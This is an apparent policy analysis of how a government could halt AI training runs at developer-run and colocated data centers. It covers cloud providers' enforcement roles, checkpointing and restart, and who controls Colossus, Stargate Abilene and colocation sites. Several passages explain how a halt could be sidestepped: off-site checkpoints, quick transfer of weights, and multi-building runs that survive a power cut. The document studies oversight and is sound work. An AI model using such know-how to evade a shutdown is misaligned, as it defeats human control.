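# AI data centers without a cloud intermediary: what control a government keeps over developer-run and colocated sites

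## What a cloud operator controls, and what is left without one

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips, wired together so they can work on a single computation. The largest such computation is a training run, in which a company spends weeks or months producing an AI model. The result is a very long list of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model or train it further.

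Many developers rent their machines from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which owns the chips. Others buy the chips and run them themselves, in their own building or in space rented from a landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty. The difference matters to governments because proposals for supervising or halting dangerous AI work often rely on the cloud company, which has records on its customers and can lock them out of the chips. A site that the developer runs has no cloud company, but the government can still deal with the developer, and usually a power supplier, a chip maker and perhaps a landlord. What each of them can do depends on which part of the site it controls.

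### The layers of a site

The bottom layers of an AI data center are the land and the building on it. The next layers are power (a grid connection or on-site generators, plus transformers and backup batteries) and cooling, without which the chips overheat within minutes. Fiber lines connect the site to the outside network. The chips are the next layer, mounted in servers and joined by fast internal links. Management software runs across all the servers, and the training run is the top layer.

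The management software is the most important layer here. At a cloud company, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), this software takes customers' requests, assigns machines to them, monitors temperature, power draw and network status, and records each customer's usage for billing. Whoever operates it has administrative control, meaning they can start or stop work on a machine or lock someone out.

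A training run stops if it loses power, cooling or its chips, but it might continue if the fiber to the site is cut. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster in training typically reads data stored on site, while a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic. Cutting the fiber would therefore cut users off from a chatbot at once.

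Six arrangements are common. In a managed cloud the provider owns and administers the machines. In bare-metal rental it hands over whole machines, on which customers run their own software. The other four are all developer-run in the sense that matters, since the developer administers its own chips. A retail colocation tenant takes some racks or a locked cage in a hall shared with others; a wholesale tenant takes a whole hall with a reserved block of power; some developers lease an entire building, and some own everything. Contracts vary a good deal, above all for whole buildings, but the usual division is this:

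| Layer | Managed cloud | Bare-metal rental | Retail colocation | Wholesale colocation | Building leased whole | Fully developer-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Developer |
| Building | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord owns, developer occupies | Developer |
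| Power inside the site | Provider | Provider | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord or developer | Developer |
| Cooling | Provider | Provider | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord or developer | Developer |
| Outside network | Provider | Provider | Carriers the developer picks | Carriers the developer picks | Carriers the developer picks | Carriers the developer picks |
| Chips | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
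| Management software | Provider | Split | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Training run | Customer | Customer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A developer gains administrative control when it moves from bare-metal rental to retail colocation. If it later moves from a cage to a hall to its own campus, it also gains land, walls and transformers. Very large projects such as Colossus and Stargate do not always fit neatly into one column.

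A cloud provider that rents out bare-metal machines can still cut them off, but it sees much less of what happens inside them. Oracle advertises that it installs no software on its bare-metal machines, and its *Security Overview* makes the customer responsible for everything from the operating system up. According to Oracle's *First principles baking security into the cloud*, the company's privileged control code runs on separate hardware outside the customer's server. Heim, Fist and colleagues note that a bare-metal provider also still controls its own network. Frontier developers use this arrangement. OpenAI, for example, rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, under a *Master Services Agreement* whose title includes the words "Bare Metal Environment".

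### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the fullest case for using cloud companies, or "compute providers", to regulate AI. It models this on banking, where regulators rely on banks, which must know their customers, keep records and refuse certain business, rather than watching every transfer themselves. The paper, by Heim and colleagues, gives compute providers four comparable roles.

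A cloud provider acts as a securer when it guards the premises, firmware and network, which helps prevent theft of model weights. It acts as a record keeper when it stores data on who rented which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it would check whether customers are who they claim to be, whether a workload is a large training run, and how much computation the run has used. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends a customer's access.

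The paper finds some of these more practical than others. It rates record keeping as highly feasible, since billing already depends on it. It considers security adequate against opportunists but inadequate against persistent experts such as state-backed hackers. It describes verification as promising, with caveats. Researchers had trained software to identify AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but on fairly standardized research jobs, and a 5% error rate may be far too high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

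Later writers have raised doubts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a customer who is trying to disguise the work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring what cloud customers do would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the provider's duties from training to running models, but people can run a freely downloadable model in so many places that a few cloud companies no longer form a bottleneck. This objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which only a few sites can hold.

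None of the four roles gives the state a legal power. When Heim and colleagues wrote, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had begun to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and the existing enforcement powers did not cover domestic developers. They wanted new authority for this. Ansari records that another order revoked Biden's in January 2025. So the intermediary, where there is one, is a company that can act and whose contract probably lets it act, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can compel it to.

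### Stopping an account and stopping a model

The cloud company looks most useful for enforcement. Heim and colleagues called stopping an account highly feasible and already common practice, but said that stopping a particular model is currently impossible unless the provider looks directly at the customer's code or data.

A cloud provider can easily revoke a customer's access to rented machines. The customer reaches the machines with credentials, and each command goes through the provider's management software, which checks it against the customer's account. The software also lists every machine the account is using. To revoke access, the provider suspends the account, which makes later commands fail. It can then shut down the listed machines and give them to someone else.

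The standard customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets it suspend any part of its services to a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to others or could expose AWS or a third party to liability. AWS can also terminate the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which seems to include requests short of a formal order. A developer spending billions will have negotiated its own terms, which are largely secret, so the standard agreement is only a guide to what a frontier developer's contract allows.

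Suspension and shutdown are different steps. According to *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a billing question answered on the AWS re:Post support forum, a suspended customer cannot reach its data or its running machines, but AWS does not immediately delete the data or terminate the machines. A training run already under way might therefore continue, with its owner locked out, until the provider terminated the machines.

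Stopping a particular model is harder because the provider doesn't know which machines it is on. Providers promise not to look at what customers store and run. AWS, for example, says it won't access customer content except to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law or a binding order. A provider can therefore know that one account has kept 20,000 chips busy for six weeks without knowing which model they are training. Heim and colleagues write that a provider could turn off "the workload of concern", but it would first need to be told which machines to switch off. They hoped that confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip confirms what code it is running without revealing the rest, might one day let providers identify those machines themselves.

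In September 2025, Microsoft was investigating press reports that a unit of Israel's defense ministry had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted phone calls. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had disabled specific subscriptions of that unit, including storage and AI services, and left other work for Israel in place. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not open the customer's content. Smith also acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access. A provider can therefore disable individual subscriptions, but it may need an outsider to tell it where to look.

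During a very large training run, switching off the cluster comes close to switching off the model, because such a run tends to have a cluster to itself. The difference between the two matters more once a finished model is in service, with copies spread over many accounts and regions.

### When the provider and the customer are one firm

Heim and colleagues intended their scheme to cover more than rented machines. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to include companies, such as Meta, that supply computing mainly to themselves. They wrote that a large technology company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to list itself as a customer.

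When a developer runs its own data centers, it is hard to say what "intermediary" means. A separate cloud provider's records count as evidence because the provider risks its own license or reputation by lying, whereas a developer that keeps the records is reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues warned that such a developer has reason to collude in false reporting, which weakens verification and enforcement in particular, and they compared this to corporations running their own banks. They proposed prudential rules, whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator.

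But those are ways of regulating a developer directly, without an intermediary. The owner of a large cluster still has duties to declare it, keep records in a standard form, and secure it. These duties give a government a named party to question and records to inspect, but they don't replace the provider's role as enforcer. A provider required to cut off a customer acts as a check on that customer. When a developer runs its own machines, the same requirement is simply an order to stop. It seems clearer to reserve the word "intermediary" for a company other than the developer that has administrative control over the developer's machines, and to acknowledge that self-supplied computing has none.

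Separate firms are not always independent either. Heim and colleagues pointed to the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, where both sides gain from fast progress. A company can also supply some of its own computing and buy the rest. Meta, their example of a firm that supplies itself, agreed in September 2025 to buy as much as $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave, as reported in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025). A government would find an intermediary for only some of Meta's work, and Meta decides which work that is.

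### Five powers inside "control"

A cloud company's control over a run consists of several abilities, and an operator can have some without the others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) divides a halt by type of activity: restricting training, the running of finished models, and the further training that adapts them. It lists the security of weights and emergency shutdown separately. For one run at one site, it is more useful to distinguish five practical abilities: knowing what is running, stopping it, stopping it without stopping other work, preventing a restart, and securing the weights. Having these abilities is different from having the legal authority to use them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) likewise separates what someone can technically interrupt from who has the authority to do it.

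Knowing what is running is the power that depends most on the intermediary. A managed-cloud provider can see how many chips are used, their type, their hours of use, their power draw and the traffic between machines, but not the model. A bare-metal provider sees less. Without either, a government loses this source of information. Ansari rates providers' billing records as usable today, but says their main limitation is that they do not cover machines on a company's own premises or combine usage across providers.

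Stopping a run takes much less, because anyone who controls a layer the run depends on can do it. A power supplier, for example, can do it without a password. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system that remains confined to data centers. Removing the cloud company changes whom a government has to ask and how orderly the shutdown is, but it doesn't make the shutdown physically harder.

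Stopping only that run requires administrative control and knowledge of which job is which. Cutting the power would also shut down the company's services to customers and any unrelated research in the same building. A developer-run site is technically better placed than a cloud to stop a single run, because the developer knows exactly which machines hold which model, but only the developer can act on that knowledge.

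Even a party with administrative control may be unable to make a selective stop if the system can't separate what must stop from what may continue. Perez recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. The order concerned access to finished models, not a training run, but the same problem can arise in training, where a party that is willing to comply and fully controls the software may still only be able to shut everything down.

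Whoever wants a training run to stay stopped has to keep the developer from resuming it on machines elsewhere. That requires controlling either the saved copies of the partly trained model or every cluster large enough to continue training it.

Securing the weights overlaps with shutting down a site, but it is a separate task. Even if training never resumes, the model may already be worth stealing, selling or running, and cutting the power does not affect copies stored elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues warn that once weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. A cloud company can help keep outsiders away from the weights, but it offers less protection against the developer, who made them and has usually been free to download them all along.

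### Checkpoints and the restart problem

Training runs fail often, and developers design their systems to recover. The chips in an ordinary large run work in lockstep, so one failed chip can halt the whole job, as *MoFa* (2025) explains. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model from which training can resume. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 38,236 explicit failures on the company's training clusters in three months, yet one job on 9,600 chips still spent up to 97% of its time making progress. The software would handle a power cut ordered by a government like any other failure.

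Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and the power fails without warning. Everything computed since the last save is gone. The cut is equally likely to come at any point between two saves, so the average loss is half the interval, 15 minutes:

100,000 chips × 0.25 hours = 25,000 chip-hours

A power cut just before a save loses the most work, 50,000 chip-hours. The average loss is 25,000 chip-hours, or $50,000 at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. That is about one part in 8,600 of the 216 million chip-hours a 90-day run would use. The downtime wastes far more computing time than the lost work, but the cut delays the run by little more than the length of the outage. Each hour without power loses another 100,000 chip-hours, and a week loses 16.8 million, nearly 8% of the run.

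These figures are realistic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's practice at this scale. The system saves its state to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at roughly 20 seconds a step, so an interruption loses nearly 28,000 chip-hours of work on average. With 100,000 chips, failures are expected every 18 minutes. A conventional restart took 10 of those minutes and left 44% of the time for training. Meta's redesign cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share to 80%.

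Besides the weights, Meta's checkpoints record the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the run's position in the training data, so that training can resume where it left off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing each checkpoint first to fast disks in the machines and then copying it in the background to durable storage elsewhere. A developer who follows that advice will have an up-to-date copy off the machines before anyone cuts the power, even if the developer never meant to evade the state.

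Moving such a copy to another site is not difficult. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes 14 bytes, two for the working weight and twelve for the optimizer's records, the checkpoint is 28 terabytes. A line carrying 100 gigabits per second transfers it in about 37 minutes. The weights alone, at 4 terabytes, take a little over 5 minutes.

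To resume the run elsewhere, the developer needs the training data and working software at the second site and, above all, enough suitable chips, which are probably already in use. With half as many chips, the rest of the run takes roughly twice as long. Losing a large cluster might delay the model by months if the developer has no other comparable cluster, but the delay could be days if it has several.

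A cloud company would have solved part of this problem. It can refuse to restart the run on its own machines and can hold on to checkpoints in its own storage. AWS normally gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its data, but not when AWS terminates for cause or at a government's request. However, the same agreement makes customers responsible for their own backups, and Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over others, or over other countries. No single provider could prevent a restart on someone else's chips. Without a cloud intermediary, a government therefore loses some ability to prevent a restart, but less than a comparison of one cloud with one private site would suggest.

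For very large runs, even the first stop may be incomplete. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably spans several buildings. Meta's redesigned system divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, and places different groups in different buildings. When a group drops out, the others keep training, and it rejoins later by copying the current state from them. The engineers wanted protection against faulty chips and cables, but the same design should also let a run survive the loss of a whole building. Cutting the power to one address would then slow the training without stopping it.

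## Who owns and runs Colossus and Stargate

Colossus is a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models. Stargate is OpenAI's name for its program of very large campuses, the first of which is in Abilene, Texas. By late 2026, only the newer half of Colossus was clearly a case of an AI developer running its own machines, although people often cite both projects as examples.

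SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now runs it as its AI division. The table shows who holds each layer of the three sites. The figures in its lower rows come from *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, entries in the research organization Epoch AI's directory of large data centers.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
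| Land | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Lancium |
| Building | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Crusoe and Blue Owl, with Oracle as tenant |
| Power equipment | SpaceX, plus the public grid | SpaceX | Lancium |
| Chips | SpaceX, though a lender may hold title to some | SpaceX, though a lender may hold title to some | Oracle |
| Management software | SpaceX, perhaps shared with Anthropic | SpaceX, perhaps shared with its customers | Probably Oracle, shared with OpenAI |
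| Use | Anthropic | SpaceX (including Cursor), Anthropic, probably Google | OpenAI |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,019,000 |
| IT power | 340 MW | 946 MW | 824 MW |
| Capital cost | $12.9 billion | $35.8 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Date of estimate | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, so a newer chip counts as more than one. IT power is the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates both from satellite images of cooling equipment, along with permits and company statements. Its methods don't always give the same figure. At Colossus 2, the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the power plant about 900 MW, both a little below Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW for the site.

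### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory and had the first 100,000 chips working in 122 days. It owned the chips, ran them and trained Grok on them, so the site had no intermediary. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Grok, agreed to take all of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had moved in by June 1. The chips stayed where they were and kept the same owner, but the developer using them now had another company above it.

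SpaceX seems to have had technical reasons for renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays on the links between Colossus 1 and its other data centers. The site holds at least three kinds of Nvidia chip. Both problems hurt training, where the chips work in lockstep, much more than they hurt a service that answers many separate requests.

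Anthropic planned to use its Colossus 1 capacity mainly to run finished models for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2. If a government ordered Anthropic locked out of Colossus 1, it would therefore probably interrupt service to Claude subscribers rather than a training run.

The best evidence on who controls the machines is SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus filed in June 2026 before the company sold shares to the public. In it, SpaceX states that it owns and operates both Colossus clusters. It sells Anthropic access under "Cloud Services Agreements", which cover storage and networking as well as chips. Cloud companies sell the same services, which suggests that SpaceX keeps at least the low-level control of a bare-metal provider. Anthropic may well run much of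 the software above that level. "Own and operate" refers to the clusters, so it doesn't by itself prove that SpaceX has title to the land and the factory shell.

### What Anthropic's agreements say about leaving

SpaceX gave the main terms in the June prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips across the two sites. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would keep ownership of its models and data. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement still let it take back the capacity for its own projects.

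Those terms are already out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared them with the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its share offering. After several amendments, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The 90 days' notice comes after that, so neither company can leave either agreement under this clause before about April 2027.

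A 90-day notice period would do little to stop a dangerous training run, since the run could finish before the notice expired. A government would need SpaceX to suspend Anthropic's access immediately, as AWS can with its customers under its standard terms. SpaceX and Anthropic's published summaries cover price, length and notice, but leave unclear whether SpaceX has the right to suspend access this way and whether a government request would trigger it.

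SpaceX did not attach the agreements to its filing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked in May whether it had considered doing so. SpaceX replied that these were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, and that if they ended, it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The reply concerned disclosure rules, but it also suggests that SpaceX expects to be able to replace Anthropic with another user of the machines.

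It is less clear that SpaceX would want to interrupt Anthropic's computing. By November it was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. An interruption might help SpaceX as a competitor, but it could cost SpaceX billions of dollars a month as a supplier. SpaceX also has reason to stay on good terms with Washington, since it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025. Few cloud companies depend on the US government in this way, and an official asking for SpaceX's cooperation would presumably know that.

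### Whether a lender owns some of the chips

SpaceX used outside money to finance some of its chips. Fortune (2026) describes a deal in which an xAI subsidiary, CTC, sold chips to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners and leased them back for use in its own data centers. Companies do this to raise cash while keeping the equipment in use. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

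Under accounting rules, such a deal counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment. PwC, SpaceX's auditor, concluded that CTC had kept effective control and that Valor was in substance a lender, with the chips as its collateral. SpaceX therefore had to record about $9 billion as debt. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the total lease obligations to Valor in SpaceX's filing at more than $20 billion.

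The auditor's conclusion does not determine who has legal title. A company can sign a bill of sale and still fail the accounting test, so Valor may legally own some of the chips at Colossus while SpaceX carries them on its books. This makes little difference to the daily running of the site. Valor might have a right to take chips back after a default, as a lender would, but nothing in the reported deal lets it log in to the machines.

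### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has about four times the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,824,000 H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW early in 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok-5, there in June 2026. It also built its own gas plant, which can power the whole site.

In August Epoch AI listed three users: SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor started as an outside customer under a compute agreement from April. By early August SpaceX had agreed to buy the company for $60 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and by December it owned Cursor and had renamed the product Grok Build, according to DevOps.com. Before the purchase, Cursor was an independent company, and SpaceX could have cut off its access. Cursor's work is now SpaceX's own and no longer goes through an intermediary.

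Google has probably become a user since Epoch AI's August estimate. Under the contract terms in SpaceX's filing, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 through June 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. The quoted terms don't name a site, but robonomics places the chips at Colossus 2. If SpaceX missed the September 30 delivery deadline, Google could, after a month's grace, terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*.

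By a rough estimate, SpaceX was renting out nearly half of Colossus 2 under the June terms. Anthropic's agreements covered about 325,000 chips, roughly 220,000 of them at Colossus 1, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2. Google's 110,000 bring the total rented at Colossus 2 to about 215,000, and SpaceX's own figures for the site add up to at least 440,000 chips. robonomics estimated the share at about 40%, using a higher count of 550,000 chips.

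The share has probably grown since then. Anthropic's bill is rising from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion a month. At the roughly $8,400 per chip that Google pays each month, the extra $1.85 billion would rent another 220,000 chips, nearly all that were left at Colossus 2 in the summer. SpaceX also needs chips for Grok, so presumably some of Anthropic's new capacity is in equipment that SpaceX has added since, or costs more per chip than Google's.

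A government that wanted to know what Anthropic or Google was doing at Colossus 2 could ask SpaceX, a separate company that has usage records and some reason to watch its rivals. SpaceX develops Grok-5 itself, so a government asking about that model would have to rely on the developer's own account. SpaceX could also suspend Anthropic and leave Grok running, but nobody outside SpaceX could suspend Grok and leave Anthropic running. Cutting power to the whole site would stop all of them.

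### Stargate Abilene

Ownership at Abilene is more divided. Lancium, an energy and land company, provides the land and the power infrastructure. Crusoe, which builds data centers, owns the buildings together with the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years and fills them with its own chips. OpenAI uses the chips but owns none of the site's physical infrastructure.

The campus has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. On September 10, 2026, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that Oracle had delivered six of them (618 MW) to the customer. Epoch AI estimates that the other two (206 MW) were in operation by November 1, based on how long the earlier buildings took.

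Oracle probably holds administrative control of the machines at Stargate's Abilene site. In September 2025 OpenAI described the site as already running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. If Abilene works like Oracle's ordinary bare-metal service, OpenAI's engineers run the training software and assign jobs to machines, but Oracle can still cut off their access.

A customer as large as OpenAI might have negotiated a different arrangement, in which Oracle hands over complete buildings and OpenAI installs its own management software down to the lowest level. Oracle would then be leasing out equipment, with no more power over a training run than a company that leases trucks has over their routes. Magouyrk's phrase about delivering buildings to the customer would fit either arrangement. Oracle's cloud brand and usual practice suggest that it runs the management software itself, but only the contract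 or the engineers could confirm this.

Assuming that Oracle does have control, Abilene, the best-known Stargate site, is a very large piece of rented cloud. The three sites in the table hold about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 and Abilene account for 54% of that, all of it with an intermediary. If about half of Colossus 2 was also rented out, only about a quarter of the total was under the control of the developer using it. This rough estimate excludes Google and Meta, which run large data centers for their own models. On these assumptions, a government could contact a cloud company about most of the capacity at the three sites, even though Colossus and Stargate are known for not needing one.

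### What Stargate itself owns

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a joint venture that would spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. Since then, OpenAI has used the name more loosely for campuses it develops with various partners.

The Stargate joint venture is not part of the chain of ownership at Abilene. Epoch AI lists Stargate as the project there, Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. The venture may have financial interests elsewhere, but an order addressed only to it would not reach anyone at Abilene who could log in to the machines or switch off the power. A government would have to address its order to Oracle, OpenAI, Crusoe or Lancium, depending on what it wanted done.

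In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more American Stargate sites, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank. At Oracle's New Mexico site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the roles are the same as at Abilene, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them. The site is still under construction, but Epoch AI expects it to hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about five times as many as Abilene. If Oracle keeps administrative control at both campuses, the amount of OpenAI's computing that has an intermediary will grow.

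A newer project in Ohio may have the opposite arrangement. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate the campus and plans a $33 billion power plant to supply it. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, and construction is due to continue through 2032. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the project's finances and will reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy has to sell.

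OpenAI is the direct tenant in Ohio, without Oracle as an intermediary. If OpenAI runs the chips itself, whether it owns them or leases them from a finance company, the campus will be developer-run and larger than any such site built so far. If it hires a cloud company to install and manage the chips, the arrangement will resemble the one in Abilene, but with a different landlord. It is unclear from the lease announcement which arrangement OpenAI will use.

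SB Energy will "operate" the Ohio campus and SpaceX "operates" Colossus, but the word probably means different things in the two cases. A facility operator keeps the power and cooling working and controls who enters the building, while a system operator controls the software on the servers. SpaceX does both at Colossus, but SB Energy seems to have agreed only to run the facility. News reports and contracts rarely make this distinction, so a statement that a company operates a data center doesn't establish whether it can stop a training run without cutting the power.

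### The Microsoft buildings next door

Crusoe is building two more buildings beside the Stargate campus in Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, they were originally meant for Oracle and OpenAI, who pulled out. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft took them. Microsoft will own the chips and will probably use them itself. Epoch AI projects 1,481,000 H100-equivalents and 672 MW of IT power there by late 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion.

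So a single location will have chips under two kinds of control. In the Stargate buildings, Oracle will probably be able to lock OpenAI out. In the new ones, if Microsoft trains its own models, no outside company will be able to lock it out. If Microsoft rents the machines to another developer through its cloud business, it becomes that developer's intermediary. Satellite images and electricity bills would not show these differences.

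### Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack

Anthropic also plans data centers of its own. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend $50 billion on American sites, beginning in Texas and New York. Its partner is Fluidstack, which builds and runs AI clusters for developers. Anthropic described the sites as custom-built for its own work.

A site built for one developer can still have an intermediary. Fluidstack might own or lease the machines and give Anthropic access, which it could presumably revoke. Or Anthropic might own the chips and hire Fluidstack to install and maintain them. Fluidstack's technicians would then have accounts on the machines, perhaps with wide powers, but Anthropic could cancel those accounts at any time. Both arrangements could use the same building, chips and technicians.

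### A test for any site

These cases differ in who can revoke the developer's access through software while the machines stay on. This is separate from physically cutting the power, cooling or cables, which a landlord or a utility might be able to do.

This ability depends on a few sets of credentials. One set controls the accounts through which engineers log in. Another controls the small management computer inside each server, which can restart the server or reinstall its software over the network. A third controls the network switches, which can isolate a group of machines. A company other than the developer is an intermediary if it has the highest level of access to any of these and the developer can't take that access away.

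Often both sides have credentials, and then it matters which side can revoke the other's. A bare-metal customer may encrypt everything on the disks but cannot stop the provider from isolating or wiping the server. A maintenance contractor may be able to do a great deal of damage in a few hours, but the developer can revoke its access.

Ownership is a poor substitute for this test. Valor may own chips at Colossus without being able to log in to them. A cloud company can lease all its chips from a bank and still lock out every customer. Corporate independence does matter, though. After SpaceX bought Cursor, the same people could presumably still have disabled Cursor's accounts, but they would have been cutting off their own employer's access.

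The test has to be applied to each developer's work rather than to a whole site, because Colossus 2 has an intermediary for Claude but not for Grok. The answer also needs a date because it can change. Colossus 1 gained an intermediary within a month in 2026, and would lose it if Anthropic left and SpaceX went back to using the chips for Grok.

A government that needs to know who controls a site should not rely on a contract alone. It could ask the supposed intermediary to disable a test account and isolate a few idle machines, then ask the developer's engineers to regain access without help. If they succeed, the developer controls the site.

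## What a colocation landlord can do to a tenant's machines

A colocation landlord cannot log in to its tenants' servers, so it is not an intermediary in the way a cloud company is. But it controls the doors, cooling and circuit breakers, so it could stop a training run. Its contract with the tenant determines when it may do that on its own initiative. A government needs legal authority from outside that contract to force it to.

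### What the landlords sell

Equinix and Digital Realty are the two largest American colocation companies. They rent out cabinets (locked frames that hold servers), mesh-walled cages and whole halls, and they also construct buildings for single tenants.

Under Equinix's contract form for state and local government customers, a tenant chooses one power circuit or two. If it chooses two, they are fed from separate parts of the electrical system, and Equinix aims to keep each cabinet's time without power below 26 seconds a month. Equinix also keeps the air entering the servers between 18°C and 27°C and installs "cross connects", cables linking one tenant's machines to another tenant's or to a network carrier's.

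Equinix sells a service called Smart Hands, in which its technicians unpack, label, move and cable a tenant's machines on the tenant's instructions. The technicians don't support the tenant's applications or have access to its data. The computer company HPE sells similar help with its own colocation service, and its *Service Description* includes pushing buttons and turning equipment on and off. So a landlord's staff already do most of the work of shutting down a cage when a tenant asks for it.

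In 2025 Equinix had about 270 data centers and Digital Realty had a little over 300. Digital Realty's sites had roughly 2.8 GW of IT capacity in total, an average of less than 10 MW each. That is less than a tenth of the capacity of one building at Stargate's Abilene campus.

Neither company publishes how much of its space is used for large-scale AI training. Both tell investors that demand from AI is strong, but that demand includes running finished models and connecting to cloud companies as well as training. Training probably takes up a small share of the shared buildings. A rack of Nvidia's recent chips draws more than 120 kilowatts, which is more than ten ordinary colocation cabinets combined, and Equinix lists as a business risk that such dense equipment may keep it from filling its older data centers.

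The share should be larger at sites for single tenants. In 2024 Equinix agreed with the Singaporean fund GIC and Canada's CPP Investments to form a joint venture of more than $15 billion for campuses of over 100 MW each. But many tenants of that size are cloud companies. Oracle, for example, has been one of Digital Realty's largest customers. If Oracle rents a hall and a developer rents Oracle's machines, the government has both a landlord and an intermediary to deal with. The case is harder when the developer rents the hall directly.

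### When a landlord may cut a tenant off

Equinix's form contract gives the tenant a license to use the space and states that this is not a lease. A licensee generally has weaker rights to stay than a tenant with a commercial lease, but it still owns the machines.

The table compares Equinix's terms with those of Verizon (2024), which resells space in Equinix buildings, and Centersquare, a smaller landlord (*Customer Master Services Agreement*, 2024). The sanctions clause comes from terms Equinix signed with Transport for London, using a form from 2020.

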